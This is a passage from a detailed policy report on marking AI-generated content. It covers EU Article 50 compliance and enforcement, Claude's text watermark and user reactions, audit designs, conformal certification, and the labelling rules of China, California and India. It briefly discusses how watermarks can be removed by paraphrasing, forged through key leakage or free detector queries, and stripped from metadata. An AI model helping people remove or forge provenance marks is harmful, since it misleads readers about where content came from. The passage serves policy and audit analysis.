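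### What a company outside the Code must show

A company that doesn't sign breaks no rule, but it has to prove its compliance in another way. In section 8 of the Guidelines, the European Commission expects it to do the following:

- demonstrate, through other adequate means, that it meets its duties under Article 50
- explain how each of its measures achieves this
- carry out, for instance, a gap analysis that compares its measures with those in the Code
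- answer more requests for information, and for access to test the four qualities, than a signatory would receive

Suppose a company's music generator puts a watermark in every song but attaches no signed metadata. The company's gap analysis would show one missing layer, and the company would have to argue that the watermark alone meets all four requirements. It could support this with test results for compressed, shortened and re-recorded songs, and with a detector that other companies' tools can use. Pointing out that metadata is lost on most platforms would be a poor argument, since a watermark can fail too.

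The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. The European Commission adds that different national authorities will assess alternatives to the Code individually. A non-signatory that sells its product in ten countries could in principle have to convince more than one authority. Delbianco and colleagues conclude that the alternatives aren't equivalent to the Code in practice.

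But the pressure has limits. The Guidelines aren't binding, so an authority couldn't fine a company merely for leaving out the gap analysis. Signatories and non-signatories face the same maximum fine, although authorities may count a signatory's work under the Code as a mitigating factor. A signatory can also withdraw by sending a letter from a senior executive, and it would lose the advantages of signing but face no penalty.

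### Which authority is in charge

Which authority decides depends mainly on who built the model. The amended Act gives the AI Office sole responsibility for providers that developed both the model and the system built on it, with some exceptions such as AI in regulated products. The Office is also solely responsible for AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

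| Case | Authority |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that trained its model | AI Office |
| An image generator built into a very large social network | AI Office |
| A start-up's writing app that runs on another company's model | National market surveillance authority |
| A newspaper that publishes a deep fake made with a bought tool | National market surveillance authority |
| A chatbot that an EU institution runs for the public | European Data Protection Supervisor |

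Under this division, two authorities can assess the same watermark. A company that trains a language model may watermark both its own chatbot's answers and the text that the start-up's app produces with the model. The AI Office would assess the watermark in the chatbot, and a national authority would assess it in the app. If one accepts a detection rate of 80 per cent and the other requires 90, the same watermark could be adequate in one product and inadequate in the other. The Code reduces this risk by giving both authorities the same list of measures, but it sets no pass mark, so they could still disagree.

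National authorities need not be technology regulators. A bill in Luxembourg gives the task to ALIA, the media regulator, which expects the Code to be an important reference in its dealings with companies.

A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's control can ask the Office to investigate. The request must state the facts and the provisions at issue. Within four months, the Office must either announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. Members of the public can also complain directly to the authorities.

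### Orders, fines and courts

National authorities can order a company to correct a system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The AI Office has the same powers and several more. Its procedure runs as follows:

1. Information: the Office asks for documents, orders access to the system or inspects the company's premises. It can also appoint outside experts.
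2. Investigation: it opens a formal case if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.
3. Preliminary findings: it tells the company what it believes is wrong and which measures it is considering.
4. Commitments: the company can offer to change its conduct. The Office may make the offer binding and close the case.
5. Decision: otherwise the Office finds a breach or closes the case. If it finds a breach, it can order changes and impose a fine.
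6. Daily penalties: if the company ignores the decision, the Office can charge up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

For a small company, the maximum fine is the lower of 15 million euros and 3 per cent of annual turnover, so a start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros risks a fine of at most 60,000 euros. The daily penalties can eventually exceed the fine, because at 5 per cent of a day's turnover per day, they reach 3 per cent of annual turnover after 219 days.

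The first numerical threshold could come from the commitments. For example, a provider under investigation might promise a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent on an agreed set of texts, and the AI Office could make the promise binding. The Office must publish such decisions, including the company's name and the main content. The figure would bind only that company, but competitors would learn what the Office had accepted and could test their own detectors against it.

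Courts make the final decision. A company can challenge the AI Office's decisions before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Decisions by national authorities go to national courts, which can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the Act. The Court could then give an interpretation of "robust" that binds every authority. It would probably explain which factors count and leave the percentage to the authorities, as it did with misled consumers in the egg case.

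### Enforcement so far

By 5 December 2026, no authority appeared to have announced a fine or a formal finding of breach under Article 50. This is unsurprising, because the duty had applied to new systems for four months and the transition for older ones had ended three days earlier. If a national authority had asked the AI Office on 2 August to look into a provider, the Office could have taken until 2 December to say whether it would act.

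The Commission has moved against generative AI under other laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) mentions a formal investigation that the Commission opened in January 2026 into X and its Grok chatbot, which had produced sexualised images of real people. The case rests on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and deals with the harm the images caused and the risks X should have assessed, so it won't settle how well a watermark has to work.

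Until the first decisions appear, a provider has only the Code, the Guidelines and its own test results to go by. Garina expects much to depend on how the authorities interpret the duties in practice. The first cases may not address what counts as adequate, because it is much easier to prove a breach by a provider that marks nothing or offers no detector than by one whose watermark survives cropping 60 times in 100.

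## What a compliance claim rests on and who can check it

Until an authority tests a watermark itself, nearly all the evidence that it works comes from the company that uses it. Commitment 4 of the Code governs how signatories produce this evidence. In the European Commission's final text, it has four parts:

- Process: a signatory writes a high-level description of how it carries out each measure and keeps it up to date.
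- Testing: it tests its marks and detectors before launch and regularly afterwards.
- Training: it makes proportionate efforts to train the staff and contractors responsible for marking.
- Cooperation: if a market surveillance authority makes a reasoned request, the signatory hands over the description and gives access to its marking and detection tools.

Signatories test and report according to internal benchmarks and industry best practice until recognised methods exist. Recognised methods are, in particular, those that the AI Office endorses after consulting the AI Board and a task force of signatories.

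### The provider writes the test and grades it

With an internal benchmark, the provider chooses the texts, their length, the edits, the false positive rate and the pass mark, then runs the test and judges the result. These choices can affect the result more than the quality of the watermark does. For example, Nemecek and colleagues found much higher detection rates for SynthID-Text at 400 tokens than at 200. A provider that tests 400-token answers could truthfully report the higher rate, although many chatbot replies are shorter.

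A signatory may involve independent experts, or test under a regulator's supervision in a "regulatory sandbox", but neither is required. The Code doesn't specify who receives the test reports or require anyone to publish them. The document that an authority can request under Commitment 4 is the high-level description, which need not include error rates. Access to the tools is more useful because it lets an inspector generate thousands of marked texts and measure the error rates directly.

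Many compliance claims will rest on tests run by another company. A start-up that builds a writing app on a model bought from a supplier may rely on the supplier's test results and documents. If 50 apps use the same model, a single internal benchmark may support 50 compliance claims, and a flaw in that benchmark would affect them all.

### Who may use a detector

The Code's access rules depend on the user and the type of content:

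| User | Detectors for files, images, audio and video | Detectors for free-form text |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Free, but query limits are possible, and signatories with under a million monthly users may charge heavy users if running costs are substantial | The signatory may refuse access for now |
| Authorities, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions, civil society | Free and without volume limits | The same, once the signatory has verified them as experts with a legitimate need |
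| People inside a closed professional setting | Access may be limited to the people who can see the output | The same |

The Code sets no procedure or deadline for verifying experts, so each provider decides who qualifies and how long they wait. Providers must stop restricting access to text detectors once more reliable ones have become state of the art. Delbianco and colleagues argue that this can discourage providers from improving their own detectors, because a weak detector justifies restricted access and its weakness depends partly on how much the provider invests in it.

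Users can ask for a detection result as a digitally signed file, which must contain at least a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and the time of the check. The Code doesn't require the file to include the score, the cutoff, the detector's version or its false positive rate.

Suppose a university checks a student's essay and gets a positive result. The provider must delete the essay immediately, so the hash can prove which text the university checked only if someone else has kept an exact copy. The student may be unable to repeat the check, because the Code names educational organisations as expert users but not individual students. Nemecek and colleagues point out that people in this position can challenge a finding only through the tools of the company that produced it.

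### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's watermark for its Claude models is the best case for comparing these rules with practice. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, describes the company as one of the first large AI developers to explain in operational terms how it intends to comply. In Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a post from 14 August, the company disclosed that:

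- the method is a version of SynthID-Text
- it adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens
- it has no practical effect on the quality or content of the answers
- it contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation
- it is sparser in code and factual passages
- it applies worldwide, because the company has no durable way yet to limit it to one region

The company supported its claim about quality with its own internal tests, which the post doesn't describe in detail, and with Google's published tests on Gemini, which is Google's model rather than the company's own. The post doesn't give error rates or explain how the company manages its keys.

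Anthropic also writes in the post that with the key "one can assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude", which invites a misunderstanding. A detector's score alone isn't enough to calculate that probability, which also depends on what share of the checked texts are marked, as the example of readers' letters to a newspaper showed. Delbianco and colleagues would forbid providers to present a score this way.

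### How users reacted

Thousands of people joined the online discussion within days. Nemecek and colleagues sort the users' objections into four claims: the watermark makes Claude's output worse, it secretly identifies users, it is so easy to remove that it is useless, and it is impossible to escape. The last two contradict each other. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. A tool meant to remove the watermark received more than 10,000 stars, a form of bookmark, on the software platform GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

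Nemecek and colleagues argue that people who can't check a company's assurances will reasonably assume the worst, and that public ignorance isn't the cause of the objections. This explains the fear of secret identification well, since outsiders can't rule it out. It is less convincing for the objection about quality, because published tests of the same family of watermarks already existed.

### What Claude's users can check now

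In August, Anthropic promised to offer a detection interface "soon". *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reported in late November that most people still couldn't test a text for the mark. By early December, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the text detector was in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply through a form. This roughly matches the Code's list of experts. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but the civil society groups it names are in the EU, so an American school can apply while a Brazilian consumer group is not among the named examples.

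Files are easier to check. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is a free public tool that runs in the user's browser and reads a file's signed metadata, but it doesn't check text.

In early November, Anthropic offered its text detector to enterprises that need to check their own Claude output to meet their legal duties. By early December, it was offering the detector to "select enterprises". This matters to companies that build products on Claude, because they may have to provide a detector for their own users and can do so only if Anthropic lets them.

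The list of exceptions also grew. Developers can change settings such as the temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely words. In November, Anthropic warned that Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changed such settings from their defaults. In December, the warning covered six older models, most of which had only just received a watermark. Anthropic was right to disclose this but didn't say what share of output was affected. A provider that tested only the default settings would miss the problem, so compliance test results need to include the settings used.

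### Which claims outsiders can check

Nemecek and colleagues sort the disputed claims by the evidence needed to settle them. Anyone can test some of the claims with public tools. Others require evidence that only the company can release, and the rest can't be settled until new bodies exist, such as an accredited auditor. The table sorts the main disputes about Claude the same way.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who can check it today |
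|---|---|---|
| No hidden characters or extra tokens | The characters in the text and the token counts | Anyone |
| The watermark harms quality, or doesn't | Claude's answers to the same prompts with and without the watermark | Only Anthropic |
| The watermark is easy to remove, or survives light editing | Editing tests against a detector that reports its score | Only organisations with detector access, and fully only if it reports scores |
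| The detector flags human text that Claude merely edited | The same detector, run on texts with a known history | The same organisations |
| The watermark identifies users, or doesn't | An inspection of how the company assigns its keys | No independent body |

Users have checked the claim about hidden characters, and their findings match Anthropic's. For most of the other claims, Nemecek and colleagues warn against confusing a family of watermarks with a deployed product. Tests of the open-source SynthID-Text show what the method can do, but Anthropic may use different settings.

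Outsiders can't settle the claim about identification because a company could trace a text without adding anything to it. It could give each customer a separate key and later check which one matches the text. This is statistically feasible. With 1,000 customers, each key would need a false positive rate of about 0.001 per cent to keep the overall rate at 1 per cent. By the length formula used earlier, a one-round watermark would then need about 245 tokens in the best case instead of 147. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, and it denies being able to trace users.

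Even the presence of the watermark is hard to confirm without the key, as Desyatirikov's audit shows. In the audit, Claude wrote out a number and then chose one of four fruits. The key and the preceding tokens determine which fruit the watermark favors, so the favored fruit should vary with the digits in a consistent pattern.

The published test of this kind can miss a watermark because SynthID-Text skips windows of tokens that have already occurred in the text. If a company's version also counts the tokens in the user's question, a test that puts the number in the question turns off the watermark in the place it measures. Desyatirikov built such a version on an open model, and the test failed to find a watermark that was still active elsewhere. It is not known whether Claude works this way.

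In a redesigned test, the probability of the preferred fruit varied by 0.57 across digits on a marked Claude model, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models that were presumably unmarked at the time. The marked model refused 44 per cent of the requests, and did so more often for some digits than others, which broke the audit's rules, so the result counted as inconclusive. An unmarked open model also varied by 0.59 on the same test. Anthropic later marked the two comparison models, and one of them then varied by the same amount as the first marked model without refusing any requests. This makes a watermark the more likely explanation, but a regulator could hardly base a finding on it.

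### An experiment on two open models

Nemecek and colleagues tested this family of watermarks by running the open-source version of SynthID-Text on Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, each model wrote one answer with the watermark and two without. One unmarked answer used the same random seed as the marked one. The other used a different seed, which gave a baseline for how much two ordinary answers differ. The researchers did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

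The limits for "no meaningful difference" were set before the test. One limit was on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model.

| Measure | Limit set in advance | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | Within 5% | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with only a new seed | None | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Preference of an AI judge for the marked answer (0.5 = none) | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.501 | 0.515 |
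| Marked programs that passed their tests | Within 5 points of the unmarked ones | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed their tests | None | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| AUROC of the detector on prose (0.5 = guessing) | None | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC of the detector on code | None | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The watermark had no measurable effect on prose beyond that of a new random seed. This is reassuring but expected, because the tested setting preserves the model's word probabilities by design. The result mostly confirms that the software works as the theory predicts.

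In the code tests, correctness didn't change on Gemma, but the share of programs that passed fell by 3.1 percentage points on Llama. The confidence interval for this drop excluded zero and extended slightly past the five-point limit. In theory, the watermark shouldn't lower average correctness across many keys, so the Llama result may come from the particular key or from the way the software implements the method. Repeating the test with several keys would help show which.

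The watermark affected detection more than it affected the code, which users had feared it would ruin. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Most programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1 per cent reached 200 tokens.

The experiment used only English prompts, and a language model rather than people judged the quality. Even so, it shows that the users' claim about quality is unlikely to be true of the method.

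### A certificate with three possible answers

The narrow certificate that Delbianco and colleagues propose would have no official legal status. The provider would have to state how predictable the texts are as part of the certificate's declared scope, and report negative results and any kinds of text the certificate doesn't cover.

The statistical part uses conformal calibration, which works as follows:

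1. The provider collects marked and unmarked texts of one kind, such as German news articles of about 400 tokens, and runs the detector on all of them.
2. It sets two error limits. Delbianco and colleagues use 1 per cent for false attribution, where the detector finds a watermark that isn't there. They use 10 per cent for false exclusion, where it rules out a watermark that is there. They consider false attribution the more serious error.
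3. For a new text, the detector works out what share of the unmarked texts scored at least as high. If this is 1 per cent or less, it rules out "unmarked".
4. It works out what share of the marked texts scored as low or lower. If this is 10 per cent or less, it rules out "marked".
5. If only "marked" remains, the answer is "watermark supported". If only "unmarked" remains, the answer is "not supported". If both or neither remain, the answer is "inconclusive".

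The shares include the new text itself, so p = (1 + k) / (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration texts in the group and k is how many of them scored at least as high (or as low). With 999 texts in each group, three invented cases would look like this:

| New text's score | Unmarked texts scoring as high | Marked texts scoring as low | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3, so p = 0.4% | 240, so p = 24.1% | Watermark supported |
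| Middling | 70, so p = 7.1% | 150, so p = 15.1% | Inconclusive |
| Low | 400, so p = 40.1% | 60, so p = 6.1% | Not supported |

A 1 per cent limit needs at least 99 calibration texts, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value would be above 1 per cent. The provider has to recalibrate whenever it changes the model, the tokenizer, the detector or the key.

Under this proposal, each signed report would include the score, both p-values, both limits, the versions, the key period and whether the text falls within the certificate's scope. The student with the disputed essay would then know how often the detector is expected to be wrong.

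### What the simulation found

Delbianco and colleagues tested the method on a simulated watermark with one tournament round. For each of six kinds of text, they drew 60 calibration sets of 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts. On average, the detector wrongly found a watermark in 0.9 to 1.1 per cent of unmarked texts and wrongly ruled one out in 9.4 to 10 per cent of marked texts, both close to the limits.

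A provider calibrates only once, so its error rate can differ noticeably from the average. The standard deviation of the false attribution rate was 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. A provider that certified 1 per cent could therefore easily have a true rate of 1.5 per cent. A certificate that gave only the nominal limit would not show this.

The limits hold partly because the detector often declines to answer:

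| Freedom of word choice | Tokens | Tokens replaced | Inconclusive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 400 | None | 1.7% |
| Higher | 400 | 15% | 51.5% |
| Higher | 1,600 | None | 5.3% |
| Higher | 1,600 | 15% | 4.9% |
| Lower | 1,600 | None | 1.4% |
| Lower | 1,600 | 15% | 51.9% |

Two texts of 1,600 tokens, edited equally, had very different chances of a clear answer because the model had more choice of words in one of them. A certificate that lists only length and amount of editing is therefore incomplete.

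In a separate test on watermarked texts of 1,600 tokens, the detector confirmed the watermark in 87.7 per cent of unedited texts but in only 3.3 per cent once 40 per cent of the tokens had been replaced. At that level of editing, 87.9 per cent of the results were inconclusive. Longer texts were easier to confirm. With a tenth of the tokens replaced, the detector confirmed about a quarter of watermarked texts at 200 tokens and 89.9 per cent at 3,200. As editing removes the evidence, the detector mostly returns inconclusive results rather than wrong ones.

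### When new texts differ from the calibration texts

The error limits hold only if the new texts and the calibration texts are exchangeable, meaning that their order could be shuffled without changing the statistics. The simulation guaranteed this by drawing both from the same process, except in the test mentioned earlier, in which a detector calibrated on unedited text wrongly ruled out the watermark in most edited texts.

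A provider could calibrate on edited texts instead, as Delbianco and colleagues recommend, and answer "inconclusive" for anything outside the certificate's scope. A detector can check a text's length and language against that scope. The most important limit is how much someone has edited the text, and nobody can verify that from the text itself.

Editing mainly affects the limit on missed watermarks, because it weakens the watermark in a marked text but leaves an unmarked text unmarked. The limit on false attribution, which protects people from false accusations, holds up much better. In the simulation, false attribution never exceeded 1.7 per cent at any level of editing. When a text's history is unknown, a cautious provider could drop the answer "not supported" and report only "supported" or "inconclusive". This would lose little information, since a missing watermark doesn't show that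 a person wrote the text.

Some writers can face a much higher risk of false attribution even when the 1 per cent limit is met, because the limit is an average over a whole kind of text. Suppose 95 per cent of essays have a false attribution rate of 0.5 per cent, but the other 5 per cent, by writers who often repeat phrases, have a rate of 10.5 per cent. The average is exactly 1 per cent, so the certificate would be correct, although one group faces 21 times the risk of the other. The texts that people submit for checking are also not a random sample. If teachers check only essays that seem formulaic, repetitive essays will be over-represented, and the false attribution rate among the essays checked will be above 1 per cent.

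After launch, a provider can recheck false attribution fairly easily by running the detector on new texts known to be written by people. False exclusion is harder to recheck because the provider needs texts that it knows were marked and that real users have since edited. It could get these from volunteers or logs, but logs raise privacy problems.

### What an outside audit would need

Nemecek and colleagues list five requirements. The company could meet the first two alone:

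1. Matched outputs: answers from the deployed model with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports a score instead of only a verdict.
2. Settings: the watermark's strength, whether the company switches it off for predictable text, and how much output this leaves unmarked.
3. An auditor: an accredited body with access to key management and detector calibration, and a way to dispute results that doesn't depend only on the company.
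4. A shared protocol: agreed metrics, text lengths, attacks and false positive rates, with separate results for each language and type of content.
5. A common interface: one way to submit a text to every provider's detector and receive a score with known error rates.

They are slightly too pessimistic about the auditor. Market surveillance authorities can already request access to a signatory's marking and detection tools, so an authority could generate matched outputs itself. But the public might never see the results, and authorities may lack the specialists to do the work. Signatories also have to make their detectors interoperable by February 2027, which will partly provide the interface, although the Code doesn't require those detectors to report error rates.

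#### Trade secrets

The objection that an audit would expose a company's confidential technology is weak when authorities do the audit, because the AI Act obliges them to protect trade secrets. Google also still uses SynthID-Text after publishing its design and code.

It is less clear whether a company should publish the settings of a deployed watermark. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing them wouldn't make removal easier, because successful removal attacks such as paraphrasing don't use the settings. This is convincing for removal but less so for forgery, because a forger who knows the window length also knows which word combinations to study. A company could reasonably publish how much of its output is unmarked and show the window length only to an auditor.

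#### Key leakage

Anyone with the secret key can forge the watermark, so a company won't want to give an auditor the key. Sharing matched outputs is less risky, but they could still help a forger learn which words the key favours. The company could avoid this by generating the matched outputs with a key it never uses for real output.

Cryptographers have also designed ways to check a watermark detector without seeing its key. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The company can use this to prove that it ran the detector properly. *DHMark* (2026) calls the general aim "public verifiability", meaning that anyone can check the evidence for a watermark but only the provider can create it.

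Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, also keep the text secret from the company. Their method has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a signed record that fixes the public key and the exact detection rule.
2. The auditor divides the text into tokens, each with the few tokens before it, and encrypts every piece so that the provider can't read it.
3. The provider applies its secret key to the encrypted pieces and returns the results, with a proof that it used the key from the record.
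4. The auditor checks the proof, decrypts the results and calculates the verdict.

The provider can refuse to answer, but it can't pass off a false result. Luan and colleagues set the detector to a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent. It detected 99.4 per cent of marked texts of 200 tokens and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts. These rates are far better than those in the experiment on open-source SynthID-Text, but they come from a different kind of watermark, which makes some words more likely than the model would. SynthID-Text in its usual setting preserves the model's probabilities, so a company that wanted this kind of audit might have to change its watermark.

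Paraphrasing still weakened the watermark substantially. Someone who can query the detector freely can use its answers to assemble a text that passes as marked, so access would need limits. The proof covers only the detector, so an auditor would have to sample a provider's output to check whether it marks everything it claims to mark.

#### Cost

Nemecek and colleagues consider matched outputs easy to produce, because the provider only has to switch the watermark off for some requests. Calibration needs more work. Certifying five text lengths and three levels of editing in each of the EU's 24 official languages, with 500 marked texts for each combination, would take 180,000 marked texts. The provider's own model can write them, and software can make most of the edits. Texts written by people are harder to collect, but the provider can rescore the same collection after every key change.

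A full audit by outside specialists would be too expensive for many small companies. Since they can rely on their model supplier's tests, it would make sense to audit the relatively few companies that supply models and watermarks. The Digital Services Act sets a precedent in EU law by requiring very large online platforms to have an independent audit every year, but the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The AI Office could avoid this conflict of interest for the largest providers by appointing the experts itself, as it already can when it investigates a company.

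## Duties written as fixed rules in China, California and India

A law can avoid much of the auditing problem by stating its own threshold. For example, anyone with image-editing software can check whether a label meets a minimum height, without a secret key or access to the provider's system. China has gone furthest with this approach. California specifies what a hidden mark must contain and what a detector must offer. India proposed a minimum label size but dropped it from the final rules.

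### China: a minimum height and a named field

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* specify who must label what, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format. Both have applied since 1 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a newsletter article that translates the standard, says that mandatory standards have almost the force of law in China and that regulators issued this one because vague rules frustrated companies. Companies had six months to prepare after the standard came out, but less than eight weeks after the EU's final Code.

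For visible and audible labels, the standard sets these rules:

| Content | Wording | Place | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "AI" or "artificial intelligence", plus "generated" or "synthesised"; or a superscript "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in between | None |
| Image | Both elements | Edge or corner | Characters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Video | Both elements | Edge or corner of the opening frame | The same height, for at least 2 seconds |
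| Audio | Both elements, spoken at normal speed; or the rhythm short-long-short-short | Start, end or a suitable point in between | None |

A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels therefore needs characters at least 50 pixels high. The shortest Chinese wording, "AI" and the two characters for "generated", is about three times as wide as it is high, so at that height it covers roughly 0.75 per cent of the picture.

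Even this standard leaves some terms open. The lettering must be "clear and distinguishable", a phrase the EU also uses, but the standard sets no requirement for contrast or opacity. Xiong writes in *The Label Mandate* that the video platform Douyin shows its labels as semi-transparent overlays in a corner of the frame. Such a label may be easy to read on a dark background but nearly invisible on a pale one, and the 5 per cent rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

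The hidden label is a metadata field whose name includes "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. It has seven entries in a fixed format:

- a label value of 1, 2 or 3
- the name or code of the company that generated the content, and the company's unique number for it
- the name or code of the platform that distributes the content, and the platform's unique number for it
- two reserved entries, which companies can use for security data

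A short program can read the field and report whether the entries are there. The label value records how certain the origin is, and it matches the three cases that the labelling measures distinguish when someone uploads a file to a platform:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell users | Matching label value |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata stating that AI generated the content | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
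| No such metadata, but the uploader declares the use of AI | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

The first two cases need only a simple check. The third is harder and can require forensic detection. Neither the measures nor the standard sets a numerical limit on how often a platform may wrongly call a real photograph "suspected".

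The hidden labels are also easy to remove or forge. The standard permits watermarks but doesn't require them, and without one, a screenshot removes the whole label. It doesn't require a signature either, so anyone can write another company's name into the field. Providers can protect the entries with a reserved code, but the standard's example of a "digital signature" is 40 hexadecimal digits (160 bits) long, the length of a SHA-1 hash and much shorter than an ordinary signature. If it is a plain hash, a forger can recompute it.

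The measures deal with evasion mainly by banning it. Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content*, a law firm's summary, explains that nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or supply tools to do so. The Cyberspace Administration has penalised accounts that posted AI content without labels. These penalties show that evasion happens, but not how much unlabelled content the platforms miss. A provider may also legally supply a picture without a visible label on request, if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

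### California: a fixed list and an extreme adverb

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 (SB 942) began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The three academics who wrote the Code's section for providers said the law had helped them "define and negotiate" the European marking rules, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*.

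Lawmakers rewrote much of the Act within two months, and the new version, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026. According to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), an overview by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Act now covers generative systems of any size that are publicly accessible in California. Previously, it covered only those with more than a million monthly users. The Act also no longer requires providers to offer users an optional visible label.

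The hidden disclosure remains. It applies to images, video and audio but not to text, and it must convey:

- the provider's name
- the system's name and version
- the time and date of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the content

An inspector can check these items one by one. The disclosure can also supply them through a link to a permanent website, which makes the list practical for watermarks. A 40-bit watermark can distinguish about 1.1 trillion pieces of content, and the website can hold the other information.

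The strength requirement is much harder to check. Under the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), a Californian news organisation, the disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Like the EU's "robust", this has no metric, test conditions or pass mark, though it sounds stricter. Signed metadata alone can't meet it because, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out, C2PA makes tampering evident but doesn't make the metadata unremovable. A watermark that survives 99 crops in 100 but not a free removal tool might pass or fail, depending on which test a court chose.

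SB 1000 also moved the feasibility clause. In the original Act, the clause qualified how difficult a disclosure had to be to remove. It now opens the provision, so the duty to include a disclosure applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". On a literal reading, a Californian provider could argue that marking a certain output is impossible. Article 50(2) leaves less room for this argument because its feasibility clause covers only the four qualities.

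For photo editing, the Californian Act is more specific than the EU rules. Providers need no disclosure for a "minor modification", which the Act lists as changes to brightness, contrast or colour, sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, converting the file format and removing noise. Software can check which of these operations a system performed, but the list applies regardless of what the edit does to the picture. Its wording covers changing a person's skin colour or cropping a witness out of the edge of a photograph, though a court might refuse to call such edits minor. The European Commission's rule depends on how an edit affects the picture's meaning, style or intent, which is better for viewers but much harder to automate.

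### California's free detection tool

Each provider must offer a free, public tool that assesses whether its own system created or altered a piece of content. The tool must accept an uploaded file or a web address, work through a software interface and report any information it finds about the content's origin. Providers may use another company's tool if it meets the same conditions. They must also collect user feedback on how well the tool works.

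Outsiders can check most of this, and the publication Indicator did so almost immediately. Its article *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test it ran in August 2026 with the human rights group WITNESS. According to Compliance Week, the test covered 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven had no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator.

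The first result suggests a breach of the law, although not every company tested was necessarily covered. The second is harder to use as evidence of a breach, because the Act specifies the tool's features but not how accurate it must be. A detector that misses half of its provider's images still "allows a user to assess" them in some sense.

The penalty is 5,000 dollars per violation, and each day counts separately. The state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue. If a court counts one violation a day, a provider with no tool for a year would owe about 1.8 million dollars, a serious sum for a start-up but a small one for the largest companies.

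### Platforms and cameras

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added duties for companies that do not generate content themselves. From 1 January 2027, online platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for standardised information about a file's origin, show users whether it exists and let them inspect it. As far as is technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip it. Sites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly supply systems that omit the hidden disclosure.

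From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must by default embed a disclosure containing the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the date and time. The requirement applies only as far as is technically feasible and compatible with widely adopted standards.

The platform rule addresses the loss of signed metadata when files are uploaded. Article 50 has no equivalent because its duties fall on providers and deployers. A researcher can easily test compliance with the platform rule by uploading 100 signed pictures, downloading them again and counting how many still have their manifests. The word "knowingly" may cause disputes, but a platform that has seen the results of such a test can hardly claim it didn't know.

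### India: 10 per cent, then "prominent"

In October 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology proposed amendments to the country's rules for online intermediaries that would have required a label on synthetic visual content to cover at least 10 per cent of the display. For audio, the disclosure would have taken up the first 10 per cent of the running time, so a ten-minute recording would have started with a one-minute notice.

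India's draft rules had a metric and a threshold that software could check. Industry groups objected that a fixed size was unworkable, and the ministry removed it from the final rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026. The final rules require a label that is prominent and easy to notice, or a spoken disclosure at the start of audio. Like California, India requires hidden information with a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible. Services that let people create synthetic content must not let them remove the label or the hidden information.

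The final rules cover audio and visual content that seems real, but not routine editing done in good faith. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and take technical measures to verify the answers. A platform that ignores the rules risks losing its legal protection against liability for what users post.

The original figure can be compared with two others on a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels:

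| Rule | Area covered | Equivalent strip across the full width |
|---|---|---|
| China's shortest wording at the minimum height | About 7,500 pixels | 7.5 pixels high |
| India's draft | 100,000 pixels | 100 pixels high |
| A failed Pennsylvania bill | 300,000 pixels | 300 pixels high |

The Pennsylvania bill would have required a mark covering 30 per cent of the content at no less than 50 per cent opacity. People would certainly notice such a label, but it would ruin the picture, and many would crop it out or use a generator that does not comply with the law.

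### A survey of 43 bills and laws

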